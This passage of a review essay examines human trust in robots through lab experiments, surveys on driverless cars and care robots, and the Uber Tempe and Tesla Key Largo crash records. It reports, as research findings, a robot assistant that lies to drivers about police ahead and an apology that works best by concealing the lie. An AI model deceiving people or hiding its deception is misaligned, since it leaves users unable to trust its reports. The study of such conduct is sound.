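In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The eight versions varied whether the robot explained itself, whether people could easily tell what it was doing (legibility) and whether they could foresee what it would do next (predictability). Explanation and legibility each raised trust in both the robot's performance and its morals. Predictability raised trust in its performance but had no significant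 effect on moral trust. That makes sense, because people can foresee what someone will do without thinking any better of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues showed 901 people a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving in a way that was either easy or hard to understand. The clearer behaviour raised performance trust by 0.73 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.38. Italian participants' moral trust was about 1.2 standard deviations higher than that of English and German participants, roughly three times the effect of the clearer behaviour. Italians may be more willing to think well of a robot, or the translated words may have different connotations.

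In the picture experiment, explanations raised people's ratings of how predictable the robot was more than the changes meant to make it predictable did (explanations accounted for 12 per cent of the relevant variation, and the changes for 7 per cent). A robot that talks clearly may make people feel that they can predict it, whether or not they can. A researcher could test this by stopping the video and asking people what the robot will do next.

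Smaller experiments with moving robots found weaker effects. In a study of 26 people, McKenna and colleagues report a difference of 0.12 between two ways of steering a robot past people, one of them designed to make its motion legible. The difference between very surprising and less surprising behaviour was 0.26 in a study of 36 people. Both studies had too few people to establish effects this small.

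*Trust in the Danger Zone* comes closer to testing predictable ability. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in a robot that judged whether a situation was threatening. Trust was around 4 when the robot's judgement matched the visible signs of danger and about 2.5 when it did not. The paper considers this rational, since people were combining the robot's judgement with their own evidence. But a robot's warning is most valuable when nobody has noticed the danger, and these results suggest that people would trust the robot least then.

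Short experiments may reveal little about the deeper kinds of trust. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* describes a model, originally of trust between people, in which trust begins with predictability, develops into a belief that the other is dependable, and finally becomes faith. Muir later tested the model for automation and found support for it. If it also holds for robots, a half-hour session mostly captures the predictability stage.

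Alaieri and Vellino thought that people need to know a robot's rules to trust it, but none of these experiments varied whether people knew them. An experimenter could tell half the participants that a robot keeps confidences except when someone's health is at risk, tell the rest nothing, and see which group confides in it more.

### Who seems to be in charge

Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) studied autonomy by itself in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*. They used the same remotely controlled Pepper robot for everyone and changed only what they told people about it. Thirty-three participants visited a house in which the robot asked them to show identification, feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance. The experimenters told 16 of them that the robot was autonomous. They told the other 17 that a person was controlling it, and showed them the control room.

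The group that believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 against 5.16 out of 7). Ratings of its reliability, ability and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did compliance with any of its requests. For instance, 13 of the 16 people who believed it was autonomous showed their identification, as did 12 of the 17 in the other group. The sincerity result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.038, and a strict correction for testing four trust scores would require a value below 0.0125. The operator also interrupted the second group five times to adjust the robot, which may have made it seem less sincere regardless of what people believed about its autonomy.

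Earlier evidence on apparent autonomy is mixed. McKenna and colleagues cite research in which people found autonomous robots more threatening and less trustworthy than other robots. Fallahi and colleagues cite a table-clearing experiment in which trust was highest at a medium level of autonomy. In a study of 32 people by Srinivasan and co-workers, participants seem to have trusted a robot with several remote operators more than an autonomous robot (a difference of 0.59) or a robot with a single operator (0.99). McKenna and colleagues removed both results as outliers, so their final average excludes the only direct comparison in their collection between autonomous and remotely operated robots.

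Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, changed how much a robot really did. Twenty-four people used a handle to guide a robot arm in the next room along a curve on a screen. The arm's target position was a blend of two inputs:

target = *γ* × robot's input + (1 − *γ*) × person's input.

When *γ* is 0 the person has complete control, and when it is 1 the robot does. Participants reported much more trust in the robot's capacity when they had less control (*γ* of 0.6 or 0.8) than when they had more (0 or 0.2), although nobody had told them which setting they were using.

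This doesn't show that people like giving up control, because the robot's input was always the correct point on the curve. If a person's hand was 5 centimetres off, the target was 4 centimetres off with *γ* at 0.2 and 1 centimetre off with *γ* at 0.8. More autonomy therefore meant better tracking, and the setting had a larger effect on accuracy than on trust. Pan and colleagues would need a robot that tracked no better than its user to find out whether autonomy itself affected trust.

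Heron and Lau tested two versions of a talking robot that ran without an operator. One version offered help unprompted, and the other waited for questions. In one task, participants had to identify a suspect among 24 faces by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. Heron and Lau analysed 24 of the 29 participants, leaving out five whose speech the robot mostly failed to understand. On one scale, converted to run from 0 to 100, trust averaged 67 for the robot that offered help and 39 for the one that waited. On another scale, it averaged 77 and 59. With all 29 participants included, the estimated advantage of offering help shrank to about 7 points on each scale, and the data were compatible with no advantage.

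Heron and Lau found that the robot that took the initiative also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84 per cent of its exchanges compared with 68 per cent of the other robot's, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they solved the puzzles. People could override either version only by ending the session. The experiment suggests that a robot can decide for itself when to speak without losing people's trust, at least if what it says is useful. It does not show how people would react if the robot took a decision they wanted to make themselves.

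### A key that stops the robot

Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023), in *Do it my way!*, varied how much participants could intervene directly as they watched a simulated robot arm bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.37 when participants could not intervene. It was 3.30 when they could press one key to make the arm retreat and another to let it try again, and 3.47 when they could also move the arm while it was stopped.

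Most of the increase came from being able to stop the arm, and fine control added little. Some participants found the adjustment keys unintuitive. Comfort followed the same pattern, rising from 1.83 to 3.20 and then to 3.43. The experiment had only 17 participants, mostly software engineers, and the analysis covered 15. Participants had to imagine the danger because no real spoon came near their faces.

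The same program drove the arm in all three conditions, so people had no obvious reason to think it more capable when they had a stop key. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the key should have raised broad trust and left strict trust unchanged. People asked whether they trust "the robot" may well be reporting confidence that the meal will go safely when they can stop the arm themselves. Alternatively, the key may have improved the meals, because participants could halt a bad approach and let the arm start again.

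No experiment here shows that being able to intervene lowers trust. Hancock and colleagues note that people who doubt a robot tend to step in sooner, so watching a robot can still be a sign of low trust. But that concerns how people use their control, while Kapoor and colleagues studied the effect of having it.

Control might also change reliance without changing trust, because the two do not always move together. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, made people wait between 1 and 20 seconds for a partner to act. Longer waits reduced both trust and reliance, online and again face to face with a robot. Making the partner more or less human-like changed how much people trusted it but not how much they relied on it. (Waiting does not always do harm. Heron and Lau's more trusted robot was also the slower one to answer, perhaps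 because its answers were better.)

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, reliance ratings rose with trust ratings but stayed above zero when trust was low. Reliance ratings also varied more when trust was low, which the paper attributes to people's uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust a robot rely on it for different reasons, such as having too much else to do.

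A fairly simple experiment could show what a stop key changes. Participants would estimate how many meals in 100 the arm would complete safely by itself, then choose whether to use it or feed the person by hand. If the key led more people to choose the arm without changing their estimates, it would have raised reliance and broad trust but not strict trust. If it also raised their estimates, it would have given them a false impression of the arm.

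### Lies, broken promises and unfair payouts

Breaking a promise is different from failing at a task, even if the practical loss is the same. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied responsibility. People were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot presented the breach as a matter of integrity and then denied responsibility.

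Retaliation is better evidence of a normative expectation than a low rating is, because a failed prediction gives people no reason to retaliate. But this was a game, where retaliating may be good tactics or part of the fun. The denial was also a second offence, since the players had seen what happened. The result suggests that people respond to what a robot's act seems to mean as well as to what they lose by it, but it does not show that they thought a robot could owe them anything outside a game.

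People may not hold a lie against a robot unless they are told that it lied. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard had people rush a friend to hospital in a driving simulation. A robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. Afterwards it gave one of several responses. None fully restored trust, but a plain apology that did not admit to lying worked better than the others. People who heard only "I'm sorry" could assume that the robot's sensors had made a mistake. If they did, the apology worked best because it hid the lie, which is a problem for anyone designing robot apologies.

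Unfairness also affects trust. McKenna and colleagues include studies by Hafızoğlu and Sen in which people played investment games with an artificial partner. A reputation for fairness raised trust by 0.50 compared with a bad reputation, in a sample of 100. Good experience with the partner raised it by 0.32 compared with bad experience, in a sample of 200. In another investment game, Zanatto and co-workers varied whether a robot's payouts were unfair to the human player, to a robot player or to both. Four comparisons, each with about 60 people, gave effects from 0.03 to 2.35. Each compared one pattern of unfairness with another, so they do not show how much unfairness lowers trust relative to fair treatment.

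When a robot fails at a task, people seem to lower their opinion of its ability more than their opinion of its warmth. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. When it failed to deliver, its average score for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 out of 100, while ratings of its warmth fell much less. The robot failed only at its tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether a lie or a broken promise would have hurt ratings of warmth more than ratings of ability, or reduced overall trust more than a failed task did.

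Harm is harder to study ethically, but Fallahi and colleagues came close with a cat-feeding task. They describe giving participants a bottle of red liquid and a bottle of clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution", with the robot recommending the clear one. Twenty-four of the 33 participants filled the bowl, and both groups later rated the robot's ethics at about 6 out of 7 on average. They did not treat the robot as if it had tried to poison a pet, perhaps because they thought the label was a mistake or assumed that no cat would ever drink from the bowl.

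### Apologies and what they restore

Naderi and colleagues followed trust through success, failure and apology. The robot showed a happy face on a small screen when it succeeded. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 changed as follows:

| | Fetching bricks | Counting stock |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
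| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

For fetching bricks, trust fell by 19.5 points and then recovered by 8.6, or 44 per cent of the loss. For counting stock, it recovered 38 per cent of the loss. Everyone saw the apology, so nobody knows how far trust would have recovered without it. People may have calmed down, or concluded that one failure was not so bad.

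The apology mainly improved people's opinion of the robot's manner. After the bricks failed to arrive, ratings of its warmth and communication recovered to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. This is reasonable, because an apology shows good manners but gives hardly any evidence that the robot will navigate better. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology after the first failure lowered trust further, though five people are too few to support a general conclusion.

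The timing of an apology may matter as much as its wording. In Robinette and colleagues' simulated office evacuation, a robot that had taken people on a detour apologised, promised to do better or gave them a reason to trust it. In tests with 319 people, each approach could restore trust if the robot used it when asking them to follow it again, but none worked when used immediately after the mistake. Perhaps people had forgotten the earlier apology by the time the alarm sounded, or had no reason to connect it with the decision whether to follow the robot.

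A single apology is also an easy test of trust repair, because a robot that keeps failing has to keep apologising. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the end, none of these had fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. Denials were the least effective, and the other three were about equally effective.

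It would be worrying if any of them had fully restored trust. Suppose the woman's robot has failed to bring the medicine on three evenings out of five, and a well-chosen sentence restores her initial trust. She would then be overtrusting the robot, and her father would be no more likely to get his pills. An explanation could justify some recovery of trust if it gave her a reason to expect better, such as that somebody has since replaced a broken wheel. An apology justifies the same recovery only if the robot has also changed.

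A promise is supposed to create an obligation. If people trusted robots on the basis of commitments, as Hawley thinks they trust each other, a promise might be expected to restore more trust than an apology. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment it did not. That may mean that people do not think a robot can take on an obligation. But they would probably also give less weight to promises from a human colleague who had let them down three times.

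## Surveys and field studies of people who use robots

Volunteers in an experiment usually spend only a short time with a robot, and do not choose the robot or the task. Surveys also reach people who would never volunteer for one, and field studies follow people as they get used to a robot. The largest recent surveys are about driverless cars.

### Asking about driverless cars

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adults in Britain about driverless taxis. KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars* gives the results of a January 2025 survey of US drivers by the American Automobile Association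 (AAA).

| Survey | Question | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | Extremely or very 7, somewhat 16, not too or not at all 71 |
| Batur and Pendyala | How comfortable would you feel riding alone in one? | Somewhat or very 24.7 |
| KQAK, on AAA | Would you trust a self-driving car, or be afraid to ride in it? | Trust 13, afraid 61, unsure 26 |
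| YouGov | How much do you trust driverless taxis? | A great deal or a fair amount 17, not very much or not at all 79 |
| YouGov | Would you be comfortable riding in one? | In any weather 12, only in good weather 22, never 59 |
| YouGov | Which taxi would you choose at the same price and convenience? | Human driver 85, driverless 6 |

The two American questions about comfort gave nearly the same result, 23 and 24.7 per cent. YouGov asked the same people three questions and got very different results. While 17 per cent had at least a fair amount of trust in driverless taxis, 34 per cent would be comfortable in one in some weather. So at least one Briton in six would be comfortable in a driverless taxi in some weather without reporting a fair amount of trust. The choice between a driverless taxi and one with a driver depends on more than trust, because someone who thinks both equally safe may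 still want a driver who can help with a suitcase.

People's ratings of a car's safety depend on the danger they are asked about. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports the answers of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County. Only 9 per cent rated autonomous vehicles such as Waymo's as safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23 per cent rated them as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 per cent for an Uber or Lyft with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21 and 13 per cent.

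The University of Southern California's survey team could not tell whether people doubted Waymo's technology or other drivers. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, people who doubt the technology lack strict trust, while those who doubt other drivers may have plenty of strict trust and lack only broad trust, since a car that drives well can still end up in a crash.

In some surveys, people compare their trust in a robot with their trust in themselves. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers. In it, 73 per cent would trust their own judgement more than a fully self-driving car's systems, but only 54 per cent said they would not use such a car. So at least 19 per cent trusted themselves more but did not rule out using one. They may have been thinking of evenings when they are tired or have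 had a drink.

People can also expect self-driving cars to arrive, or to improve, without wanting to ride in them. In a survey covered by Insurance Journal (2019), 55 per cent thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, while 19 per cent would be comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable with such cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. In AAA's 2025 survey, only 13 per cent of drivers considered the development of self-driving vehicles a priority, and 78 per cent preferred better safety systems. The share who would trust a self-driving car was also 13 per cent, but the two groups may not be the same people.

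AAA describes 87 per cent of drivers as sceptical, but it reaches that figure by adding the 26 per cent who were unsure to the 61 per cent who were afraid. A driver who has never seen a robotaxi and answers "unsure" may have no opinion.

### Changes since 2017

AAA has repeated its survey every year since 2016. In early 2017, about three-quarters of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully autonomous car, 19 per cent would trust it and 4 per cent were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The share who were afraid fell to 63 per cent late that year, then rose to 73 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports another rise, from 55 to 68 per cent in a year, apparently between 2022 and 2023.

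Fear of self-driving cars fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Kelley Blue Book's *Survey: 13% Would Trust a Self-Driving Car* reports that the 2025 survey sampled 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey was about as large, the margin of error on the difference between the two years is about 6 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

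Between 2017 and 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid fell by roughly 14 points, but the share who expressed trust also fell, from 19 to 13 per cent. The share who were unsure rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Many drivers may have become less certain as robotaxis appeared on the streets. AAA may also have changed how it offered the "unsure" answer, in which case much of the fall in fear would reflect the change in the survey rather than a change in drivers' attitudes.

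AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a separate survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people a year. Respondents watched a video about the levels of automation, and the analysis included only licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about the levels. A Level 2 car steers and adjusts its speed, but the driver must stay in control. A Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere at any time.

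For each level from 2 to 5, the survey asked how much people would trust the technology "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The question is demanding because someone who thinks a Level 5 car drives exactly as well as a person should answer that it would not reduce crashes. A Level 2 car also needs an attentive driver, so people may have been expressing broad trust in the car and driver together.

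Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose too, but comfort with robotaxis, buses and privately owned cars at Level 5 fell. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes has shaped opinion. That would explain why comfort with trains did not fall, though the survey had no question about why people had changed their minds.

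By chance, 316 drivers answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first preferred Level 5, 57 per cent later chose a lower level, and of those who first preferred no automation, 49 per cent later chose a higher one. Some of this movement towards the middle was inevitable, since nobody can go above Level 5 or below Level 0. But when each group is weighted by its size, about 35 per cent moved down and 23 per cent moved up, whereas careless answers alone would have moved about as many people up as down. These drivers do not represent the whole country, but their answers agree with the national trend.

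British opinion of self-driving cars seems to have changed little. In 2021, 73 per cent of Britons told YouGov that they would be uncomfortable as passengers in one. In 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* again found 73 per cent uneasy, the highest share of the eight countries, although the two surveys differed. Worldwide, 65 per cent of people said in 2021 that they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*. The share who said they would feel safe was no higher than 45 per cent in any country.

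People's opinion of a company and their willingness to use its robots can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo got worse while more of them would consider using it. Someone who has read about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance may think less of Waymo and still use it once it is available where she lives.

### People who have ridden in one

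In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. Riders choose to ride, so they may have been more comfortable with the idea to begin with. Only 5 per cent of adults had ridden in one, so the riders who gave those answers make up 2 per cent of adults. If those people were already keen and rode as soon as they could, the survey would show the same gap even if riding had changed no one's mind.

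Batur and Pendyala's survey gives reason to suspect that differences between riders and other people explain part of any link between riding in an autonomous vehicle and feeling comfortable in one. In the survey, 18.1 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, against 3.1 per cent of those with some college or an associate degree. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable as people with a high school education or less. Men were more likely than women both to have ridden and to feel comfortable. Riders also differ in where they live, because robotaxis operate in only a few cities.

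A ride in an autonomous car probably reassures some people. A company could find out how many by giving free rides to a randomly chosen half of a waiting list, then asking everyone on the list the same question a month later. Even then, the riders would have learned about ordinary journeys. A passenger who has had ten smooth trips knows very little about what the car does when a police officer waves it through a red light.

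### Two months with an assisted car

*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which Beggiato and co-workers followed fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. The system leaves the steering to the driver, so the car was not an autonomous robot, but the drivers had to know when to take back control.

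The drivers' trust, measured with the scale by Jian and colleagues, rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. Meanwhile, they forgot limits of the system that the manual described but that they never met on the road. Their trust therefore stayed level even as they lost some of the knowledge that should have restrained it. A study of 15 drivers on one route cannot show how common this is, but it is not unusual for people to forget a warning they have not needed.

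Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a person has met, not by time or distance. Suppose the woman who uses her home robot to deliver her father's prescription has read that it confuses similar packets. For two months her father takes only one medicine, and the robot delivers it every evening. When the doctor adds a second medicine in a similar box, she has very little experience by this measure, but she has sixty successful deliveries to reassure her and may no longer remember the warning.

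The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites studies in which drivers of partly automated (Level 2) cars often switched the system off or stopped using it altogether, and others in which drivers did something else while the system was on instead of supervising it. Trust is only one possible reason for either behavior.

People mostly say they want to keep the power to step in. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 74 per cent wanted to be able to take manual control of an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong, while only about one in five expressed trust in AI transport systems. The same share, 74 per cent, thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. In *Poll*, Ardary (2026) reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. People who want accountability think the companies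 owe them something, but a poll like this cannot show whether greater accountability would make them trust the cars more.

In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, about one person in four would step into the road more readily if the approaching car had no human driver, trusting that its makers had programmed it to stop. Roughly as many would be comfortable riding in a self-driving car. These pedestrians have no control over the car and seem to be relying on a rule in its design.

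### Care robots and older adults

Surveys about care often concern software. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. But respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. Acceptance was highest for translating for patients and lowest for deciding insurance claims. Respondents may well feel differently about physical robots, such as a machine that lifts them out of bed.

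*Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) is the best overview for robots. It systematically reviews 47 papers published between 2013 and 2024. The reviewed studies mostly took place in laboratories, and many of them involved healthy older people without age-related disabilities. In 23 of the papers, participants met a real robot. In 13 they saw pictures, videos or simulations, and in 11 there was no robot of any kind.

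Healthy volunteers' trust scores are a poor guide to how much the people care robots are meant for would trust them. A fit man of 70 can get his own pills if the robot fails, and he can see when it has brought the wrong box. A man with failing eyesight or memory needs the robot more and is less able to catch its mistakes. He might trust it more than the fit man does because he has no alternative, or less because its failures could harm him more.

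Few of the reviewed studies measured change, either. Of the 24 that used validated questionnaires, 14 gave them only after people had met the robot, 5 only before, and 5 both before and after. In one of the last five, by Fitter and co-workers, trust in a robot called Baxter rose significantly after people met it. Several of the questionnaires measured acceptance of technology as a proxy for trust. In one study, a proxy question asked whether people feared that elderly relatives would break something on the robot, which seems to measure distrust of the relatives more than distrust of the robot.

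Giorgi and co-workers asked older people separately whether they would trust a robot's advice about vitamins and about their whole medication plan, including medicines for severe illness. This is better than a single question about trusting "the robot", which would have hidden any difference between the two.

Older adults seem to want trust questions that suit robots. In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, Falcon, Hu and Rogers had 12 people aged 62 to 81 watch and use Stretch, a home assistance robot, as it did two household tasks. The participants filled in three trust questionnaires before and after, and later watched the robot fail at a task. They thought words such as "reliable" and "consistent" suited a robot, but "sincere" and "moral" did not match their idea of what builds trust in one. They disagreed about how much an error would matter, but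 said it would depend on its consequences and how often it happened.

Participants also told Falcon and colleagues that consistent performance was critical to keeping their trust. Their experience had been brief, so they were predicting how they would react. The two months of driving suggest that they may be right about the effect of steady success but may underestimate how much it would make them forget.

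### When a person may be steering the robot

When a family buys a humanoid such as 1X's NEO, a remote operator may control it inside their home. The family then has to trust the operator's skill and discretion, as well as the company that hires operators and decides how many homes each one covers.

The arrangement makes a robot's ability hard to judge from its record. In an invented example, the robot completes the prescription errand by itself on 60 evenings in 100, and an operator rescues 90 per cent of the rest. The father gets his medicine on 96 evenings (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96). If the woman expects 96 successes, her broad trust is accurate, but if she thinks the robot achieves them alone, her strict trust is 36 points too high. She will learn this when the connection fails or the operator is busy in another house. She could correct her estimate earlier if she received a monthly count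 of the operator's interventions.

The operator also changes what kind of trust is possible. Annette Baier's followers doubt that a machine can betray anyone, but an operator plainly can, for example by looking through the father's letters. An operator has duties as an employee and can make promises. If the father asks for tomorrow's dose, it matters a good deal whether the reply comes from a program or from a person who is accountable for it, and the family cannot tell which unless the robot signals that a person has connected. The family also gives up some control, since someone outside the house can move a machine around inside it. Asking the owner's permission for each session would restore part of that control, but it would delay a rescue if she did not answer.

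The closest evidence on how people react comes from the Pepper experiment by Fallahi and colleagues, which studied visitors to a research house rather than owners. Believing that a person was in control made little difference, apart from a statistically fragile drop in ratings of sincerity. Even that drop is hard to interpret, because visitors who had seen the control room could have been rating the operator's sincerity rather than the robot's, and nobody had to live with the robot afterwards. A survey of people who own remotely operated humanoids would therefore need separate questions about the robot, the operator and the company.

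## Accident investigations, court cases and legal duties

When someone is hurt in an accident involving a robot, investigators and courts have to decide who is answerable. They must work out who was meant to be in control, who owed what to whom, and what people had been led to expect. The most detailed records so far concern cars.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph on a mapped route, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs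 the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
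| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

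Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and the car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only make the impact less severe. The alert came when the car was about 12 feet from the woman, too late to give the operator any control.

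The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 versions of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

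The operator could still have prevented the death by watching the road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator's job was to monitor the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, and company policy forbade using a phone. But a television programme was streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

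Uber had to make sure someone was supervising the car. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the year before the crash, so it knew about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance.

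The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. It describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the lapse in monitoring that Bainbridge had predicted for machines that rarely fail. This is plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But the camera recorded only where she looked, which does not establish that she trusted the car. She may instead have been bored and confident that nobody would check.

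### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise, so the car was not an autonomous robot. McGee pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

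The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted before the trial. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not sound a warning or brake. The display had shown McGee a message 66 seconds earlier that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding its speed limit.

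McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and knew that the car would not stop at stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He therefore had a normative expectation that he should drive safely and a predictive expectation that the car would avoid a crash. Asking him only who was responsible would not have revealed his overtrust.

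In three months of owning his Tesla, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road.

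It is harder to establish where McGee's expectations came from. He said he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving hands-free. There was no evidence that he had seen a Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, or heard the claim by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

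The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. That share would be a lot of people across a whole fleet, but the survey is weak evidence about McGee, who knew his car could not drive itself. His strikeouts are better evidence, because they show that repeated warnings had not changed how he drove.

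Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about the obvious danger of driving without looking. Judge Beth Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a jury could find less obvious. She also ruled that the messages on the display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning injury or death. The manual did mention injury or death, but McGee had not read it, and the plaintiffs argued that it was hard to reach through the touchscreen.

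Bloom rejected a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims about defective design and inadequate warnings went ahead. Florida courts let people sue over inadequate warnings even if they never bought or used the product. Benavides and Angulo had not delegated anything to the car and may not have noticed it until it hit them, so Tesla's duty to them cannot have depended on their trust.

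Promises matter more in claims by buyers. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes a separate case in which owners accuse Tesla of making false promises about "self-driving" cars. Tesla responds that nobody has proved that all the owners saw the statement in question.

### The verdict and the appeal

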